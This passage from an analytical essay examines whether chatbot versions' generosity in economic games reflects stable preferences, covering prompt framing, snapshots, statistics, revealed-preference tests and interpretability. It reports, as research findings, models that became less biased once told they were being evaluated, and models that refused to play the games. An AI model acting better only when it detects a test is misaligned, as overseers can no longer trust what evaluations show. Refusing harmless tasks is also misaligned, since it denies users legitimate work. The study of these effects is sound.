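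A model that has learned the literature can also answer the wrong question. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That is relevant in an ultimatum game, but in this game a rejection gives Player A the whole pot. Gemma 3 offered nothing or almost nothing, and explained that it was betting the other player would accept something rather than nothing. Both explanations relied on a rule that did not apply.

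If a later version understood the rejection rule correctly, it might lower its offer without caring any less about the other player. Cook and colleagues partly checked comprehension with a "pie game" in which Player B chooses which of the two shares to take. Even a self-interested Player A does best by splitting the pie equally, and the models offered close to half. But a model that always answered "half" would also pass. A more direct check would be to ask each version what happens after a rejection and compare the allocations only if both answer correctly.

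Newer versions may recognise the games more often. Cook and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari in which the more advanced models often recognised the type of game and recalled the theoretically correct strategy. A newer model's training text may also include papers about how earlier chatbots played the same games. The same prompt could then pose a problem that is familiar only to the new version.

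A model can also recognise that someone is testing it. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that adding a sentence to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour greatly reduced bias in a donation task for almost all the models. Without that sentence, most models rarely mentioned being tested, although Kimi and Qwen did so fairly often. Such mentions are an imperfect guide to awareness because some developers publish only summaries of a model's reasoning. In one comparison, signs of awareness appeared in 2.6% of summaries and 5.1% of full traces.

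The donation task was not a dictator game, and no one appears to have measured this effect in an allocation game across successive versions of the same chatbot. But if a new version detected tests more often and gave more when it detected one, researchers would measure a rise in generosity that users might never see.

### Personas and framing

Some researchers try to make the task clearer by telling the model who it is. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, ran 10,000 dictator games with each of ten models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3.1. Each game gave the model a randomly generated persona with an age, occupation, income, personality type and other traits. In separate games, the model had to predict what a person with those traits would do.

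Ma compared the effects of 14 factors, including persona traits and features of the game, with the usual findings for people. Two of the factors have no agreed human pattern to match. The largest Llama matched people on ten factors and GPT-4o on two. Asking for a prediction raised GPT-4o's total only to four. Most models' gifts clustered at zero and one half, whereas human gifts are spread more widely.

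Changes to the situation had more consistent effects. Eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger when told the two players would meet afterwards. Ma also compared a "give" game with a "take" game, in which the dictator could take money from the recipient as well as give it. Seven of the ten models gave significantly less in the take game. Both changes shifted GPT-4o's giving in the same direction as they usually shift people's, even though most of the persona did not affect it.

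The effect of a persona depends on the model. In Cook and colleagues' experiments, the choice of persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% in any other model's. Gemma 3 also offered more with a persona than without one. If one version of a product responded like Gemma 3 and the next like the other models, giving both the same persona could produce a change in offers that would not appear without the persona.

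Emotional wording can have a similar effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used several equivalent wordings of the dictator game and compared neutral prompts with ones that induced sadness. Sadness raised giving in the reasoning models, as it does in people, but had weaker and less consistent effects in models that answered directly. The difference in giving between a model that answers directly and its reasoning successor could therefore depend on whether the prompt induces sadness.

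But a large gap between two models can persist even when the game's story changes completely. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their public goods game as a community project, with community members who made investments. Llama 3.3's average contribution went from 18.7 to 18.8 tokens out of 20. o1-mini's contributions rose moderately, but it still defected far more often than Llama. The researchers ran the new wording only once, and the two models come from different developers, so they aren't versions of the same chatbot.

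### Refusals, formats and limits

Even when the prompt is identical, researchers may end up analyzing different kinds of answers from the two versions. Some models have refused to play on the grounds that a language model can't make decisions or accept payment. Researchers usually drop such answers, and Wang and colleagues found that only four of twelve published studies reported how many answers were invalid. If an old version refused mostly in cases where it would otherwise have kept everything, its remaining answers would make it look more generous than it was. A new version that refused less often would then appear more selfish, even if both had the same tendencies.

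Arithmetic errors can have the same effect. Ma analysed only the games in which the model calculated both players' payoffs correctly, which left 96% of the games for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but only 5% for the smallest Qwen model. In a hypothetical example, two versions both give 40% of the stake in the give game and take 10% in the take game, and they play each game equally often. The old version gets the arithmetic right in every give game but only half the take games, so two thirds of its usable answers come from the give game. Its average gift is 23%, counting taking as a negative gift. The new version makes no errors and averages 15%, so the apparent drop of 8 points comes entirely from better arithmetic.

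The method of extracting the amount can also change. Einwiller and colleagues let each model answer freely, then had the same model convert its answer into figures. Using this procedure to compare two versions would change both the model that plays the game and the model that converts the answers.

Answer formats also affect models differently. When Wang and colleagues replaced open answers with 21 options in the economic games, the results changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and decision. They also tested how consistently the models chose between allocations at different exchange rates. Multiple-choice answers had made GPT-3.5 Turbo less consistent in an earlier study, but they did not make GPT-4o less consistent. Comparing the two models with a multiple-choice test could therefore overstate how much more consistent GPT-4o is when giving open answers.

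Even a number in the instructions can influence the answer. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, in two group games. They filled in a default amount and used one of four wordings to tell the model it could choose another. They measured how much this raised the probability of choosing the default amount, compared with a prompt without one. The same model could follow the default closely under one wording and almost ignore it under another. They concluded that the tendency to follow a default is a property of the prompt and model together, not of the model alone. An example amount in the answer format might have the same effect, but they did not test this.

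Token limits like the one Araujo and Uhlig used are a particular problem when the new version is a reasoning model, because only the answers with the shortest reasoning finish within the limit. These answers may favour different allocations from those that were cut off.

In consumer apps, the developer can also change the default system prompt, with or without changing the model. Einwiller and colleagues' results suggest that a change to the system prompt alone could shift the allocation. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the system prompt themselves through the API, but then they are not testing quite the same product that people use in the app.

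### The words that users send

Supporters of fixed prompts can reply that users also reuse prompts across versions. A company that has built a service on a chatbot may send the new version the same instructions it sent the old one. If the new version offers customers smaller refunds, the company needs to know, whether the cause is a change in preference or a different reading of the instructions. A fixed prompt is the right test for this purpose, because correcting for misreadings would remove part of what the company wants to measure.

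But the prompt then has to be the company's own. Few users ask a chatbot to divide a pot with Player B, and a change found with that wording may not appear when they ask about refunds. Users also phrase similar requests in many ways. In the invented example, the average change would not match what either group of users experienced, because the new version would be less generous to people who used wording 1 and more generous to those who used wording 2.

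Wording can still affect a model's answers when the prompt is conversational. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared advice about risky choices when the prompt described the same outcomes as gains or as losses. The average shift was 0.363 with both fixed templates and conversational paraphrases, well above the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. The experiment was about risk, not sharing, but it suggests that artificial templates are not the only reason models respond to framing. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), which reports a similar experiment, recommends that anyone who relies on a model for decisions test it with several wordings of their own prompt.

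Giving two versions the same prompt shows what changes for people who use that prompt, but it doesn't by itself show a change in social preference. Someone who asked Mistral Small for advice without requesting a rationale would have seen the offer rise from about 1% to 6%, and someone who asked it to play Player A would have seen it rise from 44% to 51%. But anyone claiming that version 3.2 cares more about other people would also have to explain why asking for a rationale eliminated the increase in some prompts.

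## How many versions and prompts a trend requires

Between March 2023 and January 2024, OpenAI released at least four snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and researchers have tested all four in the dictator game. The snapshots share a developer, generation and tier, so comparing them shows how much behaviour can change without a new product.

### Four snapshots of GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested the March, June and November 2023 snapshots with the same 450 prompts, which they treated as participants. Each prompt assigned one of 15 roles, such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless equities trader, from five groups: altruistic, cooperative, competitive, selfish and neutral. Within each role, they randomly varied details such as capitalisation, the partner's pronoun, the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice.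 They ran each prompt on every snapshot three times at each of two temperatures.

Most dictators gave either nothing or half. Across the three snapshots, the average gift was 44% of the money in altruistic roles, 18% in neutral ones and 5% in selfish ones. The models also played a six-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The table shows how often a typical prompt with an altruistic role led to cooperation, as calculated from the published regression.

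| Snapshot | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 51% | 70% |
| June 2023 | 49% | 83% |
| November 2023 | 82% | 89% |

The November snapshot mostly kept cooperating even when the partner never did. Phelps and Russell conclude that the later model had a better working understanding of altruism, and they attribute this to training with human feedback. But in their dictator game, with the same altruistic roles, the odds of a larger gift were about 45% lower in November than in June. With neutral prompts, gifts were slightly larger in November, though the difference was not statistically significant. So even under one product name, the direction of change depended on the game and the role.

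Cooperation also varied a good deal from prompt to prompt. If a group of roles cooperated half the time on average, the regression implies that about a third of its prompts would have cooperation rates below 27% or above 73%. Comparing the snapshots cancels out much of this variation, unless a prompt affects them differently.

*Comportamiento altruista de la inteligencia artificial generativa* (Torres-Carballo, Sandoval-Sánchez and Martínez-Rojas, 2026, Tecnología en Marcha) tested the fourth snapshot, from January 2024. The study asked it to divide €10, using Brookins and DeBacker's wording and settings, and collected 500 answers in September 2024. The snapshot gave away €3.72 on average. Only 11% of its gifts were even splits, compared with about 70% for the March 2023 snapshot in Brookins and DeBacker's results. This difference is far too large to come from random variation between answers.

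Torres-Carballo and colleagues compared their new answers with the frequencies Brookins and DeBacker had published and did not rerun the March snapshot. An unnoticed difference in how the two teams ran the experiment would therefore look like a difference between snapshots. Brookins and DeBacker's frequencies imply an average gift of about 47%, while Mei and colleagues got 35% from the same March snapshot with another prompt. That difference of 12 percentage points within one snapshot is slightly larger than the 10 points Torres-Carballo and colleagues found between the two snapshots.

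Phelps and Russell's neutral prompts also show no clear decline between March and November 2023. If both studies are right, either the drop came with the January 2024 snapshot or it appears only with some prompt wordings.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Early evidence of differences between snapshots came from arithmetic. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called almost all of them composite, so its score was close to the 50% it would have got by always giving the same answer.

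Answers can also change when the researcher has not switched snapshots. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, used a donation game in which a model either gives part of its money to a partner or keeps it. When the model knew nothing about the partner, the share of decisions to give rose from roughly 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name in the API stayed the same. With 24 decisions, as in most conditions, a rate of 60% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

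The effects of the experimental conditions were steadier. Both before and after the change, the chatbot gave less when told that its partner had previously kept a donation. A study that compares two conditions within one model may therefore hold up better than one that reports an average gift.

Most changes over time may be small. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), several chatbots repeatedly scored the same presidential actions. For most of the chatbots, scores given 25 days apart differed by 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores given one day apart. Mistral's scores differed by as much as 1.0 point, because the system behind the product had changed. A researcher who tested Mistral only before or only after that change would have missed it.

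### What repeated answers estimate

In Mei and colleagues' study, GPT-4 gave $50 in all 30 dictator game sessions, so the calculated standard error of its average gift was zero. That figure applies only to one snapshot answering one prompt. More sessions with the same snapshot and prompt could not show how the gift would change with different wording or in the next snapshot.

Allocations can vary at five levels:

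- between runs of the same prompt on the same snapshot;
- between wordings of the same game;
- between snapshots sold under one name;
- between tiers of one generation;
- between generations.

The next table shows how many runs, prompt wordings, snapshots and generations each of four dictator-game studies sampled for a single product line. For Mei and colleagues, it includes only the main prompt.

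| Study | Answers per prompt | Prompts | Snapshots within a generation | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | 30 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Torres-Carballo and colleagues | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Einwiller and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Phelps and Russell | 6 | 450 | 3 | 1 |

Unlike Affonso's study of mini and nano models, none of the four compares tiers. Some studies instead sample many different models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that only one of twelve models matched the human average of 40% in the ultimatum game, and that none matched human giving in the dictator game. These results show how the models differed from people and from one another, but not how any product changed over time.

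A simple calculation shows why extra runs can't replace extra wordings. Suppose each wording shifts each version's average gift by its own random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, on top of any shift that both versions share. Let repeated answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 13.5 points, as GPT-3.5's did in Mei and colleagues' study. With w wordings and r answers to each, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

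√(2 × (10² / w + 13.5² / (w × r)))

| Wordings | Answers to each | Total answers per version | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 14.6 points |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 14.2 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 2.8 points |

Collecting 500 answers instead of 30 hardly helps if they all come from one wording. A researcher who calculated the standard error from only the variation among those 500 answers would report 0.9 points, which is right for that one prompt but far too small for a claim about how the two versions divide money in general.

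### How often chance produces a steady series

Even a precise comparison of two versions measures only one change. If the average gifts from a developer's three releases were in random order, they would rise or fall steadily one time in three, because two of the six possible orders are steady. With four releases, there are 24 possible orders, so this would happen one time in twelve.

The chance is higher when researchers look at several developers. With three developers and three releases each, the probability that no series is steady is (2/3)³, or about 30%, so at least one steady series would appear about 70% of the time. If the researchers also tested a second game whose results were unrelated to the first, that chance would rise to 91%. With five releases per developer and one game, the chance of at least one steady series would be about 5%.

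Random order may be too favourable an assumption, because a new release often shares data and methods with the last one. If each release is instead equally likely to score above or below its predecessor, steady rises or falls become much more common.

| Releases | Steady series if the order is random | Steady series if each step is random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 12.5% |
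| 6 | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| 7 | 0.04% | 3.1% |

Under the second assumption, the probability first falls below 5% at seven releases. A researcher who predicts the direction in advance can halve every figure in the table, so six releases would then be enough.

Affonso's study contains three series of three releases within one tier, and in two of them both steps go in the same direction. At least two of the three series would do this 26% of the time if the releases were in random order, and half the time if each step were equally likely to go up or down. Three releases are therefore too few to establish that the next one will probably move the same way, but this doesn't make the changes themselves doubtful. The fall in cooperation among OpenAI's mini models is large enough to need an explanation even if the next release reverses it.

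### Four GPT generations in a gambling task

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) was designed to track risk-taking across model versions. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model completed 30 sessions of 90 choices between a certain amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The study compared the models with 747 people who had played a visual version of the task.

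GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, which gambled more often than GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not differ significantly. Estimated loss aversion, the weight a player gives to losses relative to gains, fell from 2.72 in GPT-3.5 to 0.57 in GPT-4.1. If the other parameters are ignored, a player with a loss aversion of 2.72 would refuse a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing 40 points, because it scores 20 − 54.4 = −34.4, while a player at 0.57 would accept it, because it scores 20 − 11.4 = 8.6.

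Some measures did not change steadily from version to version. When the choice was between a certain gain and a gamble that would either win or pay nothing, GPT-4.1 gambled most, followed by GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o gambled less than both. Comparing only GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 would show a fall in risk-taking, while comparing only GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 would show a rise.

The loss-aversion estimate for GPT-4.1 is also less exact than it looks, because the fitting procedure did not allow values below 0.5. An average of 0.57 means many sessions must have ended at or near that limit. The model list gives release months instead of dated builds, and its "GPT-4" is GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that four versions from one developer may not predict how models behave after a major change in training.

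Researchers could use much of this design for allocation games. The gambling task varied the payoffs from trial to trial, which let researchers estimate a preference parameter as well as an average choice. Dodivers and Rafai's multiplied donations could serve the same purpose in the dictator game if researchers repeated them over several generations.

The study also estimated how consistently each model chose the option it scored higher, and this consistency rose with every version. Greater consistency could change a model's average gift even if its preferences stayed the same. Suppose a dictator chooses between giving $50 and giving nothing, and its utility function scores the even split one unit higher. In a logit model with a consistency of 0.5, it gives $50 about 62% of the time and $31 on average. With a consistency of 2, it gives $50 about 88% of the time and $44 on average.

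The findings don't carry over to fairness or altruism, because the gambles affected only the player's own points. But they suggest caution with other games. Investing in the trust game is risky, so newer GPT models might invest more because they tolerate more risk. The dictator game avoids this problem because the dictator knows what both players will get.

### A sound comparison, step by step

The most detailed recent protocol for detecting changes between versions comes from Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which concerns safety-related behaviour such as seeking resources and refusing harmful requests. Most of it would also suit allocation games. A sound comparison would go as follows:

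1. Query dated snapshots through the API. Record the run date and the model identifier that the API returns with each answer, since the name in the request may not identify the exact build.

2. Compare models of the same tier. If the developer has renamed its tiers or dropped one, say which models were matched and why.

3. Match the reasoning settings, and test with reasoning both on and off if the models allow it. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

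4. Use several scenarios and several wordings of each. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most questions but counted each question only once in the statistics, because answers to paraphrases tend to be similar. Ten dictator scenarios with six paraphrases each would therefore count as ten independent units, not sixty.

5. Run the old and new versions in the same period, alternating between them. If a change to the provider's system affects both, it is then less likely to look like a difference between versions.

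6. Sample the old version twice and compare the two samples, which Kaplan calls a null test. The difference should be close to zero. If it is 6 percentage points, a gap of 5 points between the old and new versions means little. If the old version has published results, repeat one of those experiments as well, to check that the new set-up reproduces them.

7. Report how many answers were discarded for each version and why. In Phelps and Russell's prisoner's dilemma, about 15% of the planned games with neutral prompts are missing, compared with 4% of those with cooperative prompts.

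Phelps and Russell's study meets several of these conditions but covers only one generation. When comparing two generations, the third condition is often the hardest to meet, because an older model may have no reasoning mode and a newer one may not let users switch it off.

### When old models disappear

Developers eventually withdraw old models from their APIs, and after that nobody can ask them new questions. A researcher who later suspects that an old result depended on the prompt's wording can check only if the original study also tried other wordings. Researchers also can't test the old model with a different value for each dollar given, or repeat an experiment that discarded too many answers.

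When a version is retired before it can be compared with a later one, researchers can link the two through a version in between. They compare versions A and B while both are available, compare B and C after A is gone, and add the two differences to estimate the change from A to C. Both comparisons need the same prompts, and B must not change between them. Uncertainty grows with each comparison added. If the errors are independent and each comparison has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the standard error is about 4.2 points for the change from A to C and 6 points for a chain of four comparisons.

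Researchers can keep copies of models with downloadable weights, such as many from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and run them again later. For closed products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, researchers can compare a long series of versions only if someone tested each one while it was still available, with prompts that later researchers can reuse.

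## Whether the changes show that measured preferences are unstable

If a sound comparison shows that a new chatbot version gives $20 less in the dictator game than the old one, researchers could conclude that the new version has a different social preference. They could also conclude that neither version had one, because a real preference would not disappear with a software update. Choosing between these conclusions requires a clearer definition of a stable preference.

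### Four kinds of stability

A chatbot's choices can be stable in four ways:

- **Repeatability:** the same snapshot gives the same answers when it gets the same prompt again.
- **Price consistency:** its choices fit together when giving becomes cheaper or more expensive.
- **Carry-over:** it shows a similar concern for the other player in other games and under other wordings.
- **Persistence:** the next version behaves as this one does.

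A model's choices can be repeatable and consistent across prices but fail to carry over when the choice is described differently, or to persist in the next version. For example, a chatbot dividing 100 points might always give away 50, whatever a point is worth to either player. Its answers would be repeatable and would pass the standard test of price consistency. But it might give nothing when the prompt describes the choice as a currency sale, and its successor might give away 25 points in the original game.

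### Testing choices at different prices

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices stayed consistent as prices changed. In the social part of the experiment, the model divided 100 points between itself and another player 25 times. The value of a point to each player varied, so giving the other player a dollar cost the model more in some tasks than in others.

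The test looks for choices that contradict each other. The two in this table do.

| Task | Value of a point kept | Value of a point given | Points given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | $1 | 80 | $40 for itself, $80 for the other |
| B | $1 | $2 | 20 | $80 for itself, $40 for the other |

In task A, the player chose the $40/$80 result, though it could have bought $80/$40 for 80 points and had 20 left over, so it seems to prefer $40/$80. In task B, it chose $80/$40, though it could have bought $40/$80 for 80 points. No utility function that values money for both players can explain both choices.

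The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of several choices. A theorem of the economist Sydney Afriat shows that choices obey GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. Afriat also proposed an index from 0 to 1 of how serious the violations are. It is 0.8 in the example because every budget would have to shrink by 20% to remove the contradiction.

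A player who always gives away 50 of its 100 points gets a perfect score of 1. In task A it would end up with $100 for itself and $50 for the other player, and in task B the reverse. Each result would have required 125 points in the other task, more than the player had, so the two choices don't conflict. A score of 1 is therefore compatible with a simple habit of splitting the points in half.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's social choices averaged 0.997 over 100 sets on a consistency score where 1 means no violations of the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and 81 of the sets contained no violations. People in a parallel experiment averaged 0.967, while 99.9% of simulated players who chose at random violated GARP. The model also adjusted its giving to prices instead of always giving half. Under the CES utility function that Chen and colleagues fitted to its choices, it would give just under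 half of its 100 points when a point was worth the same to both players, and about 66 when a point was worth twice as much to the other player. Dodivers and Rafai, by contrast, concluded that GPT-3.5's gifts followed a focal point, so its response to prices may also depend on the instructions.

The model's consistency depended on how the prompts expressed exchange rates. The original prompts used the form "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues wrote the same rates as "Y points = 1 unit", the average score for social choices fell to 0.698, and 88% of the sets scored below 0.9. They suggest that the model defaulted to a "50-50 split", a common phrase in texts about dividing things. But a model that always halved its points would score 1 with either notation, so some of its choices must not have followed that rule.

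### Consistency in later models

Wang and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with four newer models. Average scores for social choices were 0.994 for GPT-4o, 0.999 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.968 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.994 for Qwen2.5 7B. Averages in comparable experiments with people range from 0.860 to 0.967.

OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, even though other experiments found large differences in how its chatbots shared money. These findings can both be true because the index measures only whether a player's choices are consistent with each other. A player who always keeps everything and a player who always gives everything away both score 1.

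Wang and colleagues gave the models 14 personas, such as a particular age or occupation. Personas changed what the models chose in economic games, but none significantly changed any model's consistency, in either social or risky choices. The same snapshot can thus make different choices under different personas and still be consistent under each. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the GARP test requires consistency within each context, which leaves open whether a model's preferences are the same in two contexts.

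More recent tests mostly concern other kinds of choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected options that were worse in every respect. But moving an option within the list, or adding a third option that nobody should want, could change how strongly a model preferred one option over another. These shifts changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent.

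The same could happen with sharing. A dictator whose Fehr–Schmidt β is close to 0.5 is almost indifferent between keeping everything and splitting evenly, so an irrelevant detail in the prompt could reverse its choice.

*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) reports a test of whether choices by GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash fit a fixed set of preferences plus random variation. DeepSeek's choices came closer to fitting than GPT-6 Luna's. But the models were choosing among 18 Apple Watches, so the test did not measure their concern for other people.

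### The argument from version change

The case against measured preferences runs as follows:

1. A preference should persist across equivalent situations.
2. Chatbots' allocations change between versions even when the prompt is the same.
3. The allocations therefore do not measure a preference.

The argument's weak point is that its first premise applies only to a single chooser. If one person gives $50 in a dictator game and another gives $20, we conclude that they have different preferences, not that neither has any. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that classical revealed-preference theory assumes one agent choosing from different budgets. A new chatbot version has different parameters from its predecessor, and often different training data, so it is more like a second person than the same person after a change of mind.

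This reply blocks the conclusion, but it also limits what we can conclude from a measurement. If each version is a new chooser, GPT-4's even splits don't assure us that GPT-5 will split evenly too. Someone who buys access to a product under one name may reasonably complain that its behaviour is unstable, even if every snapshot sold under that name was stable. The model in Wu and Xiao's donation game was unstable in this sense, because it became much more generous within days while its name stayed the same. Without knowing whether the provider had replaced the model, we can't say whether one chooser changed or another took its place.

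The reply also fails against a stronger argument that doesn't compare versions. If a single snapshot shares very differently under equivalent wordings, a change of chooser can't explain the difference. Cook and colleagues' results with reworded prompts are weaker evidence of this than they look, because one of their wordings told the model that Player A wanted as many points as possible, which changes the task. Einwiller and colleagues recorded a cleaner case in Gemini's response to "BTC" in place of "Bitcoin".

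People also change how they play when an experimenter describes a game differently, yet they still have preferences, so a change in behaviour does not by itself disprove a preference. It is more useful to ask whether a chooser's behaviour in one setting helps predict its behaviour in others.

### Carry-over in people and in chatbots

People's social preferences are often stable. According to Jackson, Manning and colleagues (*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, 2026), the economists Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk showed in 2019 that a small number of stable types can describe people's social behaviour and predict it across games.

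Jackson and colleagues reached a similar result using a language model. They gave it short profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and recorded how it played each game. They then looked for the profile whose play best matched each of 1,734 people who had taken at least five different roles in economic games. A profile fitted to all but one of a person's games predicted play in the remaining game well for almost all of these people. Most people's profiles fell into fewer than a dozen groups, though some people were much harder to fit than others. These predictions show that preferences carry over between games, but they don't show whether preferences last for months or years.

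Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, looked for the same kind of carry-over in three recent open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models completed 15 sets of simple choices, many of them about dividing money. They also played three longer games, in which players could contribute to a public good, pay to avert a shared loss or draw on a resource that might run out. The other player followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt.

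For each setting, Abels and colleagues estimated how much weight a model gave to its own payoff, the other player's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs and an environmental outcome. They also allowed for mistakes, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the last move. Otherwise, a model that contributed little because it ignored later rounds could look selfish.

Preferences estimated from the simple choices did not consistently predict play in the longer games, but estimates from one of the three longer games did help predict play in the other two. A dictator game is one of the simplest choices, so dictator gifts may not reliably predict how a chatbot will share a resource over several rounds.

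The carry-over between the longer games is harder to interpret because the models usually played with one of 24 personas. An instruction to care about equality in a persona would be repeated in every game, so the prompt could explain some of the consistency. But the personas were also present in the simple choices, which still did not reliably predict play.

Beliefs can carry over too. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked 20 models to predict what share of the money a banker in the trust game would return. Each model made a prediction from five past results, and the researchers used that prediction to generate the next five. After enough rounds, the predictions depend mainly on the model's initial expectations.

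GPT-4.1's expectations were the closest to actual human returns, which average 37%, while GPT-5.2's were lower. Yan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 play the banker. When they predicted its returns from its own expectations, the typical error was 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.127 when they used the human distribution. The improvement is small, and predictions that assumed no particular starting expectation were already fairly accurate because GPT-4.1 had seen one past result before choosing. Even so, the finding suggests that a chatbot may return what it expects people usually return. If so, a new version could be less generous because it has learned a different description of human behaviour.

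### Changing generosity from inside the model

If a chatbot has a disposition to share, something inside the model should produce it. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for that mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as equality.

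The search began with two dictator-game prompts that differed in one word. The model gave 49.1% of the money when the prompt called the model "generous", 22.1% when it said "selfish", and 46.4% with no such instruction. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's activity under the two prompts and picked out 2,048 features, about 0.02% of the total, that consistently differed, including under eight other pairs of prompts. Most were in the model's middle layers.

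They then sorted some of the features by the kind of task that activates them. Of these, 328 were more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as mathematical word problems, and 327 were more active in tasks that need quicker judgements, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

To test whether the features affect giving, the researchers kept the "generous" prompt but replaced the features' activity with the values recorded under the "selfish" prompt. Replacing the reasoning group's activity cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Replacing the quick-judgement group's activity cut it by 1.0 point, and replacing that of a random set of the remaining features cut it by 0.6. The reverse replacement raised giving under the "selfish" prompt.

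Zhang and colleagues also combined the two groups into a single adjustment and applied it while the model played other games under a neutral prompt. As investor in the trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money. It sent 43.2% when the adjustment was in the generous direction and 2.8% when it was in the selfish direction. Contributions to a public good and ultimatum offers also changed as expected. The adjustment had almost no effect on three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, so it did not simply make the model output larger numbers.

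These experiments are good evidence that the same internal activity can influence sharing in several games, which counts against the idea that each allocation is only a reaction to the wording of one prompt. But the researchers found the features by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so the features may represent an instruction to play a role. Adjusting them in either direction changes how much the model gives, but does not prove that they cause it to give 46.4% without intervention.

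It is also unclear whether the features represent altruism. The adjustment that made the model more generous also raised the lowest ultimatum offer it would accept. Altruism would give a responder no reason to demand more, since refusing an offer costs the proposer money. A tendency towards even splits would explain both the higher offers and the higher demands. The unadjusted model's play is not very altruistic either. Under the square-root formula, an altruist who gives 46% as dictator would send more than that as investor, because every dollar sent is tripled, but Llama sent only 16%.

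Zhang and colleagues studied only one version of Llama. Repeating the work on an earlier or later version could show whether these features change when giving does. The comparison would need care because features found in one version may have no exact counterpart in another.

### Where a change could enter during training

Two studies have followed models through post-training, but they measured opinions on social and political questions instead of allocations. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation, which includes training on people's rankings of answers, usually follows.

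Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models repeatedly during both stages. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in the models' answers, and it did so early. When a small Llama was trained on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. When the same model was trained on different examples, it became more supportive of immigration instead.

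Preference optimisation with standard data usually changed opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the similar values that the preferred and rejected answers tended to express. When they used pairs that expressed opposing values, preference optimisation could change the model's opinions too. With one method, even the standard data raised support on the topic of climate change by 27 points.

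Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the training data more tightly. They mixed answers typical of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in proportions from 0% to 100%, and trained three models on each mixture. On questions covered in training, the models usually ended up more one-sided than their data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture could remove this lean, but a common form of preference optimisation on the same mixture left it almost unchanged.

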